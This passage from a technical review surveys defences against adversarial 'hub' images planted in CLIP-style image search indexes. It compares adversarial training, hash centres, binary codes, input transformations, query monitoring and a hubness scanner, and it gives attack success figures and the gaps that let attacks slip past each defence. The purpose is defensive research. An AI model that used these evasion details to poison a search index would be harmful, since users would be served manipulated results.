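Accuracy also falls quickly as the budget grows. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested TRAG at the same budget, average accuracy under attack was 44% at a budget of 1 and 22% at a budget of 4. The classification tests use two attacks stronger than the plain PGD used in the retrieval tests. As with hashing defences, a stronger attack might lower the retrieval figures.

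Most of the evidence for newer defences that alter the picture before encoding it, as blurring and compression do, also comes from classification tests. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) presents a method that responds to a possible attack by adding its own perturbation. On a collection of flower photographs, it raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 28% at a budget of 4, while lowering accuracy on clean pictures by only one point. No adversarially trained model in the same comparison exceeded 5%. But older defences of this type did well until attackers planned for them, so the important test is an attack that includes the counterattack in its optimisation.

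Zhang and colleagues tried such a test on hubs, using ordinary transformations including compression, blur and colour changes. Hubs prepared with these transformations in mind still came first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% without the defence. A more careful attacker could probably do better. With the transformations, the share of captions that returned the right photograph first also fell by an average of 14.1%.

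### Hash centres without class labels

The central codes in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* and similar defences depend on class labels, which a web-scale collection of captioned pictures does not have. The obvious substitute is to treat a picture's own caption as its only relevant item and everything else as irrelevant. With $b_c$ for the caption's code and $b_j$ for the codes of the $N$ other items, the formula becomes

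$$b^\star = \mathrm{sign}\Big(b_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} b_j\Big)$$

Each bit of the caption's code $b_c$ is +1 or −1, and the average of the other codes lies between those values. The average can cancel the caption's bit if all the other items share that bit, but it can never reverse it. The central code is therefore the caption's code. Without classes, a hash-centre defence becomes a binary version of TeCoA and loses the stability that came from averaging over many pictures.

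TRAG suggests a better substitute. It uses 1,000 class names as reference points, and the original CLIP estimates how relevant each name is to each picture, so no picture needs a label. The names don't have to cover the database. With only the ten names from CIFAR-10, TRAG still beat the other training methods in Cui and colleagues' main classification test.

Defences of this family exist for cross-modal hashing, including Yu and colleagues' FPAD. Another method, *DRFGD*, separates the features that resist attack from those that don't, then uses the resistant ones to generate training examples. Both reportedly improve resistance to attack, but for hashing models much smaller and narrower than CLIP.

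### Whether binary codes protect an index

An engine might round CLIP's vectors to bits to save space. Researchers disagree about whether this also protects against attacks by erasing small perturbations. Liu and colleagues, who developed DiffHash, write that rounding makes perturbations harder to find than they are for classifiers. *DRFGD*, however, attributes the high vulnerability of cross-modal hashing to its discrete, low-dimensional codes.

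Measurements support the pessimistic view. In the semantic-aware training study, an undefended 32-bit model had an mAP of 77.5 on NUS-WIDE. A single PGD step, which changed each pixel by at most one level, cut this to 63.9, and ten steps cut it to 13.5, not much better than a random ranking.

A calculation gives a similar result for CLIP-like vectors. Suppose an engine divides the space with 512 random planes, much as NeuralHash does with 96. At a budget of 16, a picture perturbed to match a sentence in ImageBind was about 16 degrees from it, while genuine matches are about 73 degrees away. The perturbed picture's code would differ from the sentence's in about 46 bits, and a genuine match's in about 208, so the perturbed picture would still rank first. A hub's lead is narrower, at about 190 bits to 205, and the randomness of the planes would make it less reliable. But the same randomness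 would make honest results less accurate, and an attacker who knows the planes can target the bits directly.

### Checking pictures before they enter the index

Query monitors cannot detect a perturbed picture already in the database, because the queries that retrieve it are typed by honest users. At most, the monitors could catch an attacker who refines a picture by calling the engine's own encoder thousands of times.

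The upload is then the best time to stop the attack. A check at that point can take several seconds, which would be far too slow for a search, and a false alarm delays one upload instead of rejecting a customer's query. The check can also measure how many different queries would return the image, which is what makes a hub harmful.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) presents an open-source scanner that does this for an existing index. The scanner runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then compares each count with the median, in units of the median absolute deviation, because a hub's extreme count would inflate the mean and standard deviation. If five items have counts of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 400, the last is only two standard deviations above the mean but 398 median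 absolute deviations above the median.

The scanner also groups queries by subject and measures how evenly an item's appearances are spread over the groups. If a share $p_j$ comes from group $j$ of $n$, the spread is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 0 for an item that appears for only one subject and 1 for an item that appears equally for all subjects. Hubs made for all queries scored 0.92, and hubs made for one subject scored 0.06.

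Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in databases of about 5,000 COCO or food photographs. The scanner ranked nine of them among its ten most suspicious items and all ten among its top 20. These hubs may have been easier to find than real ones would be, because the attack optimised vectors directly without having to produce pictures that matched them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, perturbed pictures came close to the ideal position but did not reach it.

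In a scan of a million ordinary web passages with no planted items, no passage scored above 10, while the hubs planted in the smaller tests scored between 13 and 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have raised no false alarms on this text. A picture database needs its own trial, preferably with typed queries as the sample, because a hub that attracts captions may attract far fewer pictures.

Hubs aimed at one subject are harder to detect. In a test with 15 harmless universal hubs, none of ten subject-specific hubs ranked in the scanner's top ten. All ten ranked there when the scan used only queries on the targeted subject, but a defender doesn't know which subject that is. Reviewing ten pictures for each of 40 subjects would mean checking up to 400 of the 5,000 in the database.

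Some hubs would barely stand out. The single-word hubs of Zhang and colleagues came first for only 0.2% of captions on other subjects, about 50 captions, which is fewer than the most popular ordinary photograph did. A picture aimed at a single query would come first even less often. Habler and colleagues also did not test attackers who know about the scanner, and they leave flagging items during indexing to future work.

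Adjusting scores at search time has a similar limit. Normalisation that lowers the scores of pictures matching too many typical queries cut universal hubs' share of first places from 85.1% to zero, but hubs aimed at a group of related captions still ranked first for 95.3% of those captions.

To detect narrowly targeted adversarial images, a search engine could compare each upload's neighbours under its main encoder with those under a second, unrelated one, much as Apple planned to use a second hash. Perturbations rarely transfer between such encoders, so a large difference between the two sets of neighbours would be a warning sign. But benign images also produce differences, and the check's false-alarm rate is unknown.

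### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it relied on | Does this hold in a joint embedding? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-shifted triplet, now FARE | Training can limit how far a descriptor moves | Yes, and a frozen original makes it work better | Measured in text-to-image search at a budget of 2, not on hubs |
| Anti-collapse triplet, now TeCoA | Known matches and non-matches | Yes, if pictures have captions | Measured in the same test, weaker than FARE |
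| Hash centres | Many pictures sharing a label | Rarely, though reference texts can partly replace labels | Reported for cross-modal hashing, inferred for CLIP |
| Rounding to binary codes | Small changes flip few bits | No | Measured on hashing models, calculated for CLIP-like vectors |
| Altering the picture before encoding | An attacker who does not expect it | Only until attackers adapt | Prepared hubs still came first for 24.6% of captions |
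| Query monitoring and quotas | Attackers who send many similar searches | No, if the attacker perturbs a stored picture in advance | Inferred from how the attack works |
| Screening the database | Planted items that match unusually many queries | Yes for universal hubs, only within the right subject for others | Measured with planted vectors in small databases |
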